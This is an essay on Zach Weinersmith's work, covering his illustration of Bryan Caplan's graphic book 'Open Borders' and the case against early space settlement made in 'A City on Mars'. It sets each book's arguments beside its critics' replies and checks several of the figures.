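Bryan Caplan, a libertarian economist at George Mason University, wrote the argument of *Open Borders*, and Weinersmith drew the book. Caplan wanted to make a graphic book because many of his arguments were thought experiments, which he believed worked better as pictures. Weinersmith was his first choice of artist, but they had never met. Caplan recalled in Hickey's *Bryan Caplan on open borders* that he added Weinersmith on Facebook and waited a few weeks, "very strategically", before mentioning the project.

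Weinersmith initially turned Caplan down. He and Kelly were finishing *Soonish*, which they delivered a month before their second child was born. A few days after declining, and after talking it over with her, he changed his mind because Caplan's book sounded fun and important. Caplan announced it on Econlib (2016) under the working title *All Roads Lead to Open Borders*. He hoped that professors would assign it as a secondary textbook and that he and Weinersmith would appear on a panel at Comic-Con.

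Caplan and Weinersmith described their method in *Case for Open Borders*, a late 2019 episode of the libertarian podcast Free Thoughts. Caplan made detailed storyboards with old comics software and pictures from Google Images. Weinersmith reinterpreted them in loose pencil, took notes from Caplan and inked the pages, and Mary Cagle coloured them. Most of the jokes are Caplan's, but Weinersmith added sight gags, such as the tie that the cartoon Caplan wears in all weathers.

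Weinersmith had his own reasons for taking part. He had already read Caplan's *Cato Journal* essay against immigration restrictions, which he said had firmed up a belief he was leaning toward. His father's family were Polish Jews who came to New York. While researching, he found that one sister had stayed behind in the 1920s and that her entire branch of the family was later killed. He didn't know whether she had been unable to leave or had chosen to stay. He compared the Jewish refugees of that period with people trying to leave Syria and Xinjiang, and was troubled that so few people seemed to be affected emotionally by the present numbers.

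His political hopes were more modest than Caplan's. The American left had become strongly pro-immigrant, which it had not been 30 or 40 years earlier, and he wanted to give left-wing readers an argument that would last if the mood changed. When a host asked whether the work had made him more libertarian, he answered, "I have no comment on that matter." These remarks show that he favours much freer migration, but not that he accepts every argument he illustrated.

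### The case for letting people move

Caplan's economic argument starts from the fact that pay depends heavily on where a person works. A barber from Mexico cuts hair no faster in Texas, but the customers there are richer and pay more. In an earlier academic version of the argument, *A Radical Case for Open Borders*, Caplan and Naik (2014) report that moving to the United States raises an unskilled Mexican worker's pay by about 150 per cent and an unskilled Nigerian's by more than 1,000 per cent. The economist David Henderson, who reviewed *Open Borders* for the Hoover Institution, gives the book's "wage multiplier" as 1.5 for Mexico and over 13 for Nigeria. The Mexican figures don't match, because a rise of 150 per cent is a multiplier of 2.5. Henderson may have mistaken the increase for the multiplier.

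If pay roughly reflects what workers produce, a border that keeps people in poor countries also reduces world output. Caplan asks readers to imagine a million farmers stuck in Antarctica. They barely feed themselves, but on good land they would grow a surplus and sell it to everyone else.

A podcast host asked whether remote work would weaken the argument. Caplan joked that Weinersmith could draw SMBC from Haiti and enjoy the low cost of living. But even after 25 years of the internet, an Indian programmer who moves to the San Francisco Bay Area still earns about three times as much. Caplan admitted he couldn't fully explain this but inferred that being there must make people more productive.

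The book takes its estimate of the total gain from the development economist Michael Clemens. In *The case for open borders*, a review for *The New Yorker*, Poll (2020) writes that free movement would raise world output by 50 to 150 per cent, and puts the gain at about $75 trillion a year. Caplan and Naik give a range of 67 to 147 per cent, and Caplan usually says that open borders would roughly double world output.

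A calculation with round numbers shows how much migration this requires. Suppose a worker produces $2,000 a year in Haiti and $20,000 in the United States, the tenfold increase Caplan usually cites. Moving adds $18,000 a year to world output. Gallup polls found that about 600 million adults would move permanently if they could. If each of them added the same amount, world output would rise by $10.8 trillion, only about a seventh of $75 trillion. At that rate, reaching the full $75 trillion would take more than four billion migrants.

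Caplan and Naik expect migration to build up, because each group of arrivals makes the next move easier, so the doubling is not a forecast of what would happen if everyone who now wants to move did so. After the United States opened its border with Puerto Rico in 1904, hardly anyone came at first, but by 2000 more Puerto Ricans lived in the mainland states than on the island. Caplan and Naik think poor countries could lose half their people over a generation or two.

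Caplan also makes a moral argument, borrowing a thought experiment from the philosopher Michael Huemer. Marvin, a hungry man, is on his way to buy food when an armed guard turns him back, and he starves. The guard has done more than fail to help, because he has stopped Marvin from helping himself. Caplan says would-be immigrants are in a similar position. They want to work for willing employers and rent from willing landlords, rather than receive charity, and the government stops them.

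Marvin's case puts the burden of proof on those who would keep people out, but it leaves open how much harm would meet that burden. One of the podcast hosts suggested that citizens have something like an ownership stake in their country and may want a say in what it becomes. Caplan called the idea "rather totalitarian". He said that his parents were born in the 1930s and that their children and grandchildren have since replaced most of the culture they grew up in, which nobody thinks the government should have prevented. This is a good answer to anyone who wants to freeze a culture, but it is weaker against someone who accepts change from within and asks only for control over who joins.

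Caplan proposes "keyhole solutions" for the remaining worries, a term he takes from the economist Tim Harford. Just as surgeons now often make a small cut where they once amputated, Caplan thinks governments should fix a specific problem with as little harm as possible. If immigrants cost too much, a government could make them wait for benefits or charge them an entry fee. If voters fear immigrants' politics, it could delay citizenship. He doesn't exactly endorse these measures, but he thinks they are far better than exclusion.

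Poll objected to one of Caplan's examples, his praise for the temporary-worker programmes of Gulf states such as Qatar, where employers have confiscated passports and physically abused workers. In Econlib's *Open Borders in the New Yorker*, Caplan replied that such abuses are bad but less bad than shutting people out, and that workers know the risks and may face abuse at home too. His reply supports letting workers go to Qatar if the only alternative is keeping them out, but it does not justify leaving them unprotected once they arrive.

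### Budgets, wages and culture

Milton Friedman, the free-market economist, said that a country could not have both free immigration and a welfare state. Caplan answers him with a 2016 study by the National Academies, which estimated that a new immigrant brings American governments $259,000 more in taxes than they spend on benefits, in present value over the long run. Poll mistakenly describes this net figure as tax revenue. For immigrants who didn't finish high school, the estimate is a net cost of $117,000 each, and open borders would bring many more of them.

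As a rough estimate from these figures, if all other immigrants brought in $259,000 each, those without a high-school education would have to make up about 69 per cent of arrivals before the average fell below zero. The real threshold would be somewhat higher, because the $259,000 average already includes them. This estimate assumes that each group's balance stays the same however many people come. Caplan and Naik were more cautious in 2014, writing that the total effect "could end up being highly positive or highly negative".

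The evidence on wages has a similar limit. George Borjas and Lawrence Katz of Harvard estimated that Mexican immigration had reduced the pay of American high-school dropouts by 4.8 per cent in the long run. Caplan thinks this loss is too small to justify keeping immigrants out, and would use fees or taxes on immigrants to compensate those who lose. Henderson largely agrees with Caplan, and this was his only substantive criticism. The estimate is based on about a million legal immigrants a year and 11 million illegal ones. Nobody knows how tens of millions of arrivals in a few years would affect wages, which might rise for dropouts who speak good English.

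Two cases come closer to the scale Caplan has in mind. Israel had 4.6 million people in 1989 and took in 700,000 from the Soviet Union between 1990 and 1997. Native wages seemed to fall by about 5 per cent but had recovered by 1997. By comparison, the population of the United States would grow by 60 per cent, by Gallup's figures, if everyone moved to their first choice of country. In China, the larger case, hundreds of millions of farmers moved to the cities, and output grew twentyfold between 1976 and 2014. But China was also introducing markets in those years, so migration can't explain all of the growth, and the migrants stayed under the same government.

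Caplan takes seriously the objection that immigrants from badly governed countries might vote for bad government. He grants that a billion Nazis arriving in a democracy would probably take it over, but replies that immigrants actually come in waves, and each wave has time to adapt. Many also arrive half-assimilated, since about 1.3 billion people now speak fluent English.

Much of this works best for the United States. C4SS's *Open Borders*, a sympathetic review from an anarchist think tank, points out that immigrants commit less crime than Americans partly because Americans commit so much. In Germany in 2017, asylum applicants, refugees and illegal immigrants were about 2 per cent of the population but 8.5 per cent of crime suspects. Part of the gap arose because many of the newcomers were young men, who commit more crime everywhere. C4SS also doubted that immigrants to countries with less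 widely spoken languages would assimilate as easily. Caplan later said that a chapter on other countries was the first thing he would add. He thought immigration worked perhaps 20 per cent less well in Europe, which would still make it worthwhile.

Garett Jones, Caplan's colleague at George Mason, later developed the cultural objection in *The Culture Transplant*. He warns that admitting millions of people from the poorest nations would reduce innovation and make all of humanity poorer. Caplan (2023), in *The Case for 50 Percent Open Borders*, answers that Jones has accidentally made a case for radical liberalisation. A warning about the poorest countries gives little reason to keep out people from the rest. But it still applies to the people who would gain most from moving, who are central to Caplan's estimate.

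Caplan writes in Bet On It's *The Borjas-Caplan Immigration Debate* that Borjas instead mostly argues that immigration research is poor, so experts know little more than anyone else. If Borjas is right, the predicted doubling of the world economy is as uncertain as the feared effects on wages and culture. That is a reason to open borders in stages and measure the effects, though this would give up part of the gain Caplan hopes for.

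### What the drawings add

Weinersmith thought that drawing could show readers immigrants as ordinary people and let them see Caplan's tone towards them. Caplan admits that he can seem strident in person, but his cartoon self is relaxed and friendly throughout. Reason's reviewer thought the arguments in *Open Borders* were more sophisticated than sceptics of the genre might expect, and described the cartoon Caplan fighting a red devil in a necktie over immigration from countries where people trust each other less.

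Weinersmith had the most influence over the book's most difficult image. Caplan wanted to show the photograph of Alan Kurdi, the three-year-old Syrian boy who drowned in 2015, almost unaltered. Weinersmith worried that it would seem exploitative in a book full of jokes, and their editor wanted to remove it. They settled on a silhouette, but Poll still found it hard to reckon with a cartoon of the dead child.

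She liked the playful style but thought it often reduced people to caricature, with generic slums, anonymous thin brown people and a smuggler drawn as a coyote in sunglasses. Caplan replied that nearly all the slums came from photographs of real places and that Weinersmith had humanized even minor characters. He conceded the criticism of the coyote but thought it was funny.

C4SS had hoped for a mixture of Caplan's libertarian and Weinersmith's liberal views but found "Caplan's ideas, Weinersmith's presentation". The pictures also make the estimates look firmer than they are. The book shows Caplan serving readers a trillion-dollar blueberry pie of a single size, though the estimates behind it range from 50 to 150 per cent. The evidence is in 19 pages of notes, which Henderson read in full and mostly found overwhelming.

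Weinersmith's author page at Penguin Random House lists *Open Borders* as a New York Times bestseller too. The book brought him online abuse from people he called "literal actual Nazis". Caplan wanted him to illustrate a second graphic book, *Build, Baby, Build*, about housing regulation, but by then Weinersmith was too busy, so Ady Branzei drew it. Weinersmith interviewed Caplan about it. In Bet On It's *Weinersmith and Build, Baby, Build*, Caplan conceded that *Open Borders* had neglected housing, which matters a lot for a plan that could double a country's population. When *Open Borders* came out, Weinersmith had already started another research-heavy book with Kelly, which grew out of the space chapters of *Soonish*.

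## A City on Mars: the case against settling space soon

While the Weinersmiths were writing the space chapters of *Soonish*, SpaceX began landing its used boosters, and the couple had to keep updating the number of landings until the publisher took the manuscript. Permanent settlements off Earth, where people would work and raise children, suddenly looked close. The couple planned a hopeful book about how to govern these settlements, though their editor told them never to use the word "governance" in a book for the general public.

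About two years into the four or five they spent on the book, the Weinersmiths began to doubt much of what advocates of space settlement said. An early surprise was how little carbon the Moon has. Carbon makes up about a fifth of the human body, and anyone who wanted to grow an apple tree on the Moon would have to ship in the carbon for its wood. Problems like this piled up until the manuscript was a long list of bad news without a thesis. Zach Weinersmith told 80,000 Hours that their editor insisted they state their main point, and that they cut about 30 per cent of the text once they had done so.

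The Weinersmiths kept a fact only if learning it would change somebody's plan for a settlement. A chapter on communes became an academic paper, and a planned chapter on how to write a Martian constitution was left out. By then they were calling themselves "space bastards". Some people with similar views prefer "space humanists", but Zach Weinersmith thinks "bastard" is more appropriate.

*A City on Mars* came out in November 2023. It won the 2024 Hugo Award for Best Related Work and the 2024 Royal Society Trivedi Science Book Prize. In 2026 Weinersmith said it was the couple's best-selling book.

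In December 2024, the National Space Society, an American group that campaigns for space settlement, published a reply to the book. *Critique of “A City on Mars” and Other Writings Opposing Space Settlement* (Skran, 2024) spends about 70 pages going through the book chapter by chapter. Although Skran has led the society, he concedes more than the paper's title suggests.

The Weinersmiths reject most of the popular reasons for settling space, including the hope that new land there will end war. Weinersmith pointed out that nobody could stop the war in Ukraine by offering Russia a piece of Antarctica, and Skran agrees that settlement won't prevent war. The Weinersmiths take two reasons seriously. The "cathedral of survival" is the idea that humanity should eventually have a second home in case something destroys the first, even if the builders die long before it is finished. The "hot tub argument"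 is that people who buy a hot tub don't have to prove it will improve the world, so people who want to live on Mars shouldn't have to either.

### What cheaper launch changes

The Weinersmiths accept that launch has become much cheaper. By Weinersmith's rough figures, putting a kilogram into orbit cost about $1 million in 1957 and $10,000 by 1970, then hardly got cheaper for more than 40 years. From about 2015 the price fell by roughly three-quarters, to around $2,000 in 2024. He credits reusable boosters, simpler designs and a change in NASA's contracts, which used to pay companies more when their rockets cost more. He thinks denying that launch prices have fallen dramatically is close to a conspiracy theory.

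But he also recalls that after the first big fall in price, enthusiasts around 1970 expected the trend to continue and planned cities in space. Weinersmith likes the writer Michel van Pelt's remark that forecasts about space were all too low until Apollo 8 flew round the Moon in 1968, and all too high afterwards.

Elon Musk's timetable in 2024, according to the 80,000 Hours interviewer Luisa Rodriguez, was to land people on Mars in 2029 and have a city of a million people there 20 or 30 years later. Skran doesn't believe this either, and expects serious construction of such a city to be at least 20 years away.

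Weinersmith estimated that Starship, the giant rocket SpaceX is developing, could lift the mass of the International Space Station in two or three launches. He said this solves only one of "a long chain of problems" for someone who wants to mine the Moon.

### Whether space can pay

Space-based solar power shows how far launch prices still have to fall. A panel in orbit produces about ten times as much power as one of the same size on the ground, so launching it is worthwhile only if that costs less than installing ten on the ground. A panel weighs about 20 kilograms. At $2,000 a kilogram, getting it to orbit costs $40,000, or $4,000 for each ground panel it would replace, while an ordinary panel sells for a few hundred dollars at most.

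This comparison could change, because a panel built for orbit could be far lighter than a 20-kilogram ground panel, much of which is glass and frame. If it weighed a fifth as much and the launch cost per kilogram fell to a fifth, the $40,000 would fall to $1,600, or $160 for each ground panel replaced. Launch cost would then no longer rule the idea out, and the decision would depend on Weinersmith's other objections. The power has to be beamed to a large receiver on Earth, somebody has to repair the panels, and equipment in constant sunlight needs big radiators because a vacuum carries no heat away.

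Skran answers the point about repairs well. Robots could replace broken modules, and space has no sandstorms or hurricanes. He concedes that beaming power to the ground is "not a sure thing" and suggests using it in orbit instead, for example in server farms that shed their heat through "a black piece of metal". That would work, but a black plate at room temperature radiates roughly 900 watts per square metre from its two sides combined, so a one-megawatt server farm would need a plate of more than 1,000 square metres.

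Space mining would have to compete with mining on Earth. Most asteroids are loose piles of rubble, and Weinersmith said only about a dozen both come conveniently close and are rich in platinum and similar metals. The Apollo missions brought back less than half a tonne of rock, and he can't think of any material that would have covered the missions' cost in that quantity.

Skran replies that most of the material would stay in space for use in habitats and fuel, with platinum as a by-product. He also points out that cheap goods can still make money, since supermarkets survive on margins of about 3 per cent. But mining would then depend on customers in space, who are supposed to need mining to afford being there. Someone has to pay for the first habitats before the materials are cheap. His suggestions include a tourist resort in low orbit and a cruise ship circling between the Earth and the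 Moon. He agrees with the Weinersmiths that advocates have exaggerated the value of helium-3, a rare gas that some hope to mine on the Moon.

### Bodies and children

The longest single stay in space lasted 437 days, but a return trip to Mars would take two or three years. Astronauts' hip bones lose about 1 per cent of their density a month, even with intense exercise six days a week. Many astronauts come back with worse eyesight, and the cause may also affect other nerves. Almost all this evidence comes from space stations, where people are weightless. Gravity on Mars is about two-fifths of Earth's, and nobody knows whether that is enough to prevent the damage.

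Weinersmith does not object to informed adults taking these risks. But a settlement also needs children who grow up healthy enough to have children of their own. Scientists have sent quail eggs, rats, geckos and fish into space, but they have never run the obvious experiment of keeping rats in orbit for several generations.

The existing results are hard to interpret. Early work suggested that female rats stopped having reproductive cycles in space. The cycles came back when researchers waited longer, so the stress of the journey had probably stopped them.

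The Weinersmiths' strongest argument concerns having children on Mars, and it is as much about ethics as biology. Zach compared having children there now to a couple having babies in Chernobyl "just to see if it works". He and Kelly also found three advocates who had said, in some form, that natural selection would have to take care of the children.

Skran considers most of the material on weightlessness irrelevant, because no serious advocate expects settlers to live without gravity. His society favours large rotating stations, which would press people against the outer wall as strongly as gravity does on Earth. On whether children could grow up safely in Martian gravity, he writes that he agrees with the Weinersmiths and wants "to see some experiments first". He asks for an orbiting laboratory where rodents could breed at different levels of gravity, and thinks it could give a good idea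 of the answer within a decade.

Weight is a problem for rotating stations. Skran cites a 1975 NASA design for 10,000 people whose structure would weigh 150,000 tonnes, about 300 times as much as the International Space Station. He says this would take "only 1,000" Starship launches. At $2,000 a kilogram, the structure would cost $300 billion, or $30 million per resident, before adding air or radiation shielding.

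Skran would therefore build with material from the Moon. Weinersmith objects that anyone who can mine the Moon and launch the material into orbit has already mastered space, and might as well live where the material is. The rodent experiments could settle much of this disagreement. If mammals can develop normally in Martian gravity, Weinersmith's objection is a good one. He acknowledges that if they can't, a rotating station may be the only place to raise a child off Earth.

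The Weinersmiths also suggested a compromise in which children could grow up on a rotating station near Mars and move to the surface once their bodies had matured. Skran hadn't seen the idea anywhere else, and he built his own plan for settling Mars around it.

### Mars as insurance against extinction

Weinersmith would spend nothing on space settlement if the aim were to get humanity through the next century. A settlement that could survive the loss of Earth would need about a million people, and perhaps far more. The lowest estimate he and Kelly found was 100,000, from the engineer Casey Handmer, who assumed big advances in robotics. Skran writes that even a million people on Mars probably wouldn't be enough.

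Trade would make independence even harder. Making advanced computer chips depends on a world economy of billions of people, but chips weigh so little that a single ship could carry a huge supply. Settlers who could import them so easily would have little reason to learn to make them. Even after growing for decades, a colony could therefore die out soon after the people on Earth did.

A space settlement would also have to feed itself. The best test so far is Biosphere 2, a sealed greenhouse in Arizona where eight people lived for two years in the early 1990s. They spent most of their time growing and preparing food but still lost a lot of weight, and at one point the managers had to pump in oxygen. After a year, the crew had split into two factions that weren't speaking. Weinersmith still thinks the experiment basically worked and wishes someone had kept running it for 30 years.

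Biosphere 2 covered 3.14 acres, or about 0.4 acres per person. At that rate, a million people would need nearly 1,600 square kilometres of sealed greenhouse, about twice the area of Singapore. Better farming might greatly reduce this area, because the designers gave only half an acre to intensive agriculture.

Even a badly damaged Earth would be easier to live on than Mars. Earth would still have air, and people who wanted a refuge there could dig a hole or build a city under the sea.

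Skran calls this argument a straw man, since hardly anyone except Musk talks about a backup in the near future. He agrees that an independent settlement is probably more than a century away, and concludes that people should hurry. He reasons that if catastrophe comes soon, humanity is lost whatever it does, and if it comes very late, there is time to settle space slowly. If it comes in between, only a civilisation that has pushed hard will survive, so he thinks pushing hard can help and does no harm.

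This reasoning works only if pushing hard for settlement doesn't make a catastrophe more likely, which the Weinersmiths dispute. An object moving at three kilometres per second carries about as much energy as its own weight in TNT, and at low-orbit speed it carries nearly seven times as much. Weinersmith worries about a world in which many countries and companies are moving millions of tonnes around in space.

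Asteroids pose a similar problem. Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro pointed out in 1994 that anyone able to push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it. An asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs hits Earth perhaps once every 50 to 100 million years, so the chance in any century is between one in a million and one in 500,000. Protection against such an impact is worth having only if the chance that someone misuses the technology is even smaller.

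Skran replies that settlers will have no reason to attack Earth, and that people spread across the solar system would be much harder to kill in a single war. He dismisses frightening stories about the distant future as speculation, but his own case for hurrying also depends on guesses about how long civilisation will last.

Rodriguez asked Weinersmith whether advanced AI could solve these problems sooner. He said it might, for instance by finding a drug that stops bone loss, and admitted that he could no longer predict what AI would look like in five years. But he said an ecosystem would still grow at "the speed of saplings", and any such technology would be available on Earth too. He added that if settling Mars becomes possible once everyone has the equivalent of 100 robot butlers, it will be an aesthetic choice by a rich civilisation rather than an urgent task, and that he would probably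 stay at home in his orchard.

### A town with no way out

Under many proposals, a company would build the first settlement, so the Weinersmiths read the economic research on company towns, where nearly everyone's job depends on a single employer. These towns were often less sinister than their reputation. A company running a mine far from any city has to build housing to attract workers, and because it subsidises the housing, it wants people to leave when they stop working there. But this means workers who strike can lose their homes.

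Economists judge how badly a company that runs a settlement could treat residents partly by how easily they can leave. Workers could leave even the worst West Virginia mining town by train, but on Mars the next ship home might be two years away, and a neighbouring settlement might not have enough oxygen to take anyone in. The company would have this power over residents even if its managers were decent.

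Skran says the chapter raises serious issues that advocates have to answer. He proposes that every settlement guarantee uncensored communication and set aside money to send each unhappy newcomer home. He also wants a different company to own the ships. These rules would work well near the Moon, which is a few days from Earth. They would help less on Mars, because people with money for a ticket would still have to wait for the planets to line up, and people born there might not be able to live in Earth's gravity.

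### "Wait and go big"

The Weinersmiths recommend doing the research now and sending settlers later, in large numbers over a few years, which they call "wait and go big". Weinersmith joked that a place is ready for human reproduction once it has four Starbucks. A large settlement could have several employers, more doctors and better care for children who need it.

Given a budget the size of NASA's, they would start with three kinds of work:

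- breeding experiments that begin with simple organisms and move gradually towards humans
- many sealed ecosystems like Biosphere 2, to find the smallest size and the best mix of species
- research on international space law and on how to govern a small outpost

Researchers would eventually combine the biological work on the Moon, perhaps in a greenhouse inside a lava tube where goats could breed. The Weinersmiths leave rockets off the list because they expect satellite businesses to keep improving them anyway.

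Skran's best objection is that technology doesn't develop like this. Engineers learn to build large things by building small ones first, and he expects the first ship to Mars to carry perhaps 24 people. He adds that humans have always migrated in small groups, without waiting for hospitals at their destination. His engineering point is good, but the history is less helpful because the people who crossed into the Americas arrived in a place with breathable air.

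He also accuses the Weinersmiths of waiting for technologies to develop on their own, which is unfair given their research plan. He is enthusiastic enough about their proposals for sealed ecosystems to think his own society should start a project on them. The two sides are surprisingly close on what to fund next.

Skran and the Weinersmiths would still disagree if the experiments answered every question about biology and cost. Skran thinks settlers have always accepted terrible risks, and he values space as a refuge for minorities who can't live as they want on Earth. If some settlements edit their children's genes and others forbid it, he sees no reason for people on Earth to stop either group. The Weinersmiths give more weight to the children, who have no say, and see no emergency that would justify the risk.

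### Who gets a say

The hot tub argument fails if one person's move to Mars puts other people in danger. The Weinersmiths think it could, because space law leaves so much unclear. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from claiming territory in space, and companies and individuals can't claim it either. But the United States interprets the treaty as allowing people to take and keep resources.

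The Moon's most useful ice lies in permanently dark craters near the poles, which Weinersmith thinks cover only hundreds of acres. Under the American interpretation, a company could melt all of the ice, load it onto a ship and leave without claiming the ground, and the ice wouldn't return on any human timescale.

The Artemis Accords, an American-led agreement from 2020, also let countries ask others to stay out of a "safety zone" around a base. Weinersmith thinks this is reasonable, since a spacecraft landing nearby would blast the base with sharp dust. But the accords set no size for the zones, and one zone could cover much of the best land. He thinks this gives nuclear powers new ways to provoke each other, though he doesn't expect it to start a world war. He thinks other people are therefore entitled to a say.

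The Weinersmiths would copy the system for the deep seabed, where a company needs permission from an international authority and may have to share some of the benefits with poorer countries. Weinersmith sees little risk in this. If the Moon holds nothing worth mining, slow rules do no harm, and if he is wrong about that, companies will at least know the rules.

Skran thinks there is a lot to lose. He argues that nobody will pay for the research the Weinersmiths want unless investors can own what they extract, and notes that the seabed authority still hadn't finished its rules for mining. The society's predecessor campaigned against the Moon Agreement of 1979, which would have put lunar resources under international control. Skran would rather let ownership rights to those resources develop through practice, and by November 2024 the accords had 48 signatories. But he accepts that countries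 need a fair way to divide the few best sites on the Moon.

Weinersmith doesn't expect to get the system he wants. He said that international law seldom addresses a problem before it arises, and cited the scholar James Clay Moltz's view that space law exists partly because the superpowers frightened themselves by exploding nuclear weapons in space in the early 1960s.
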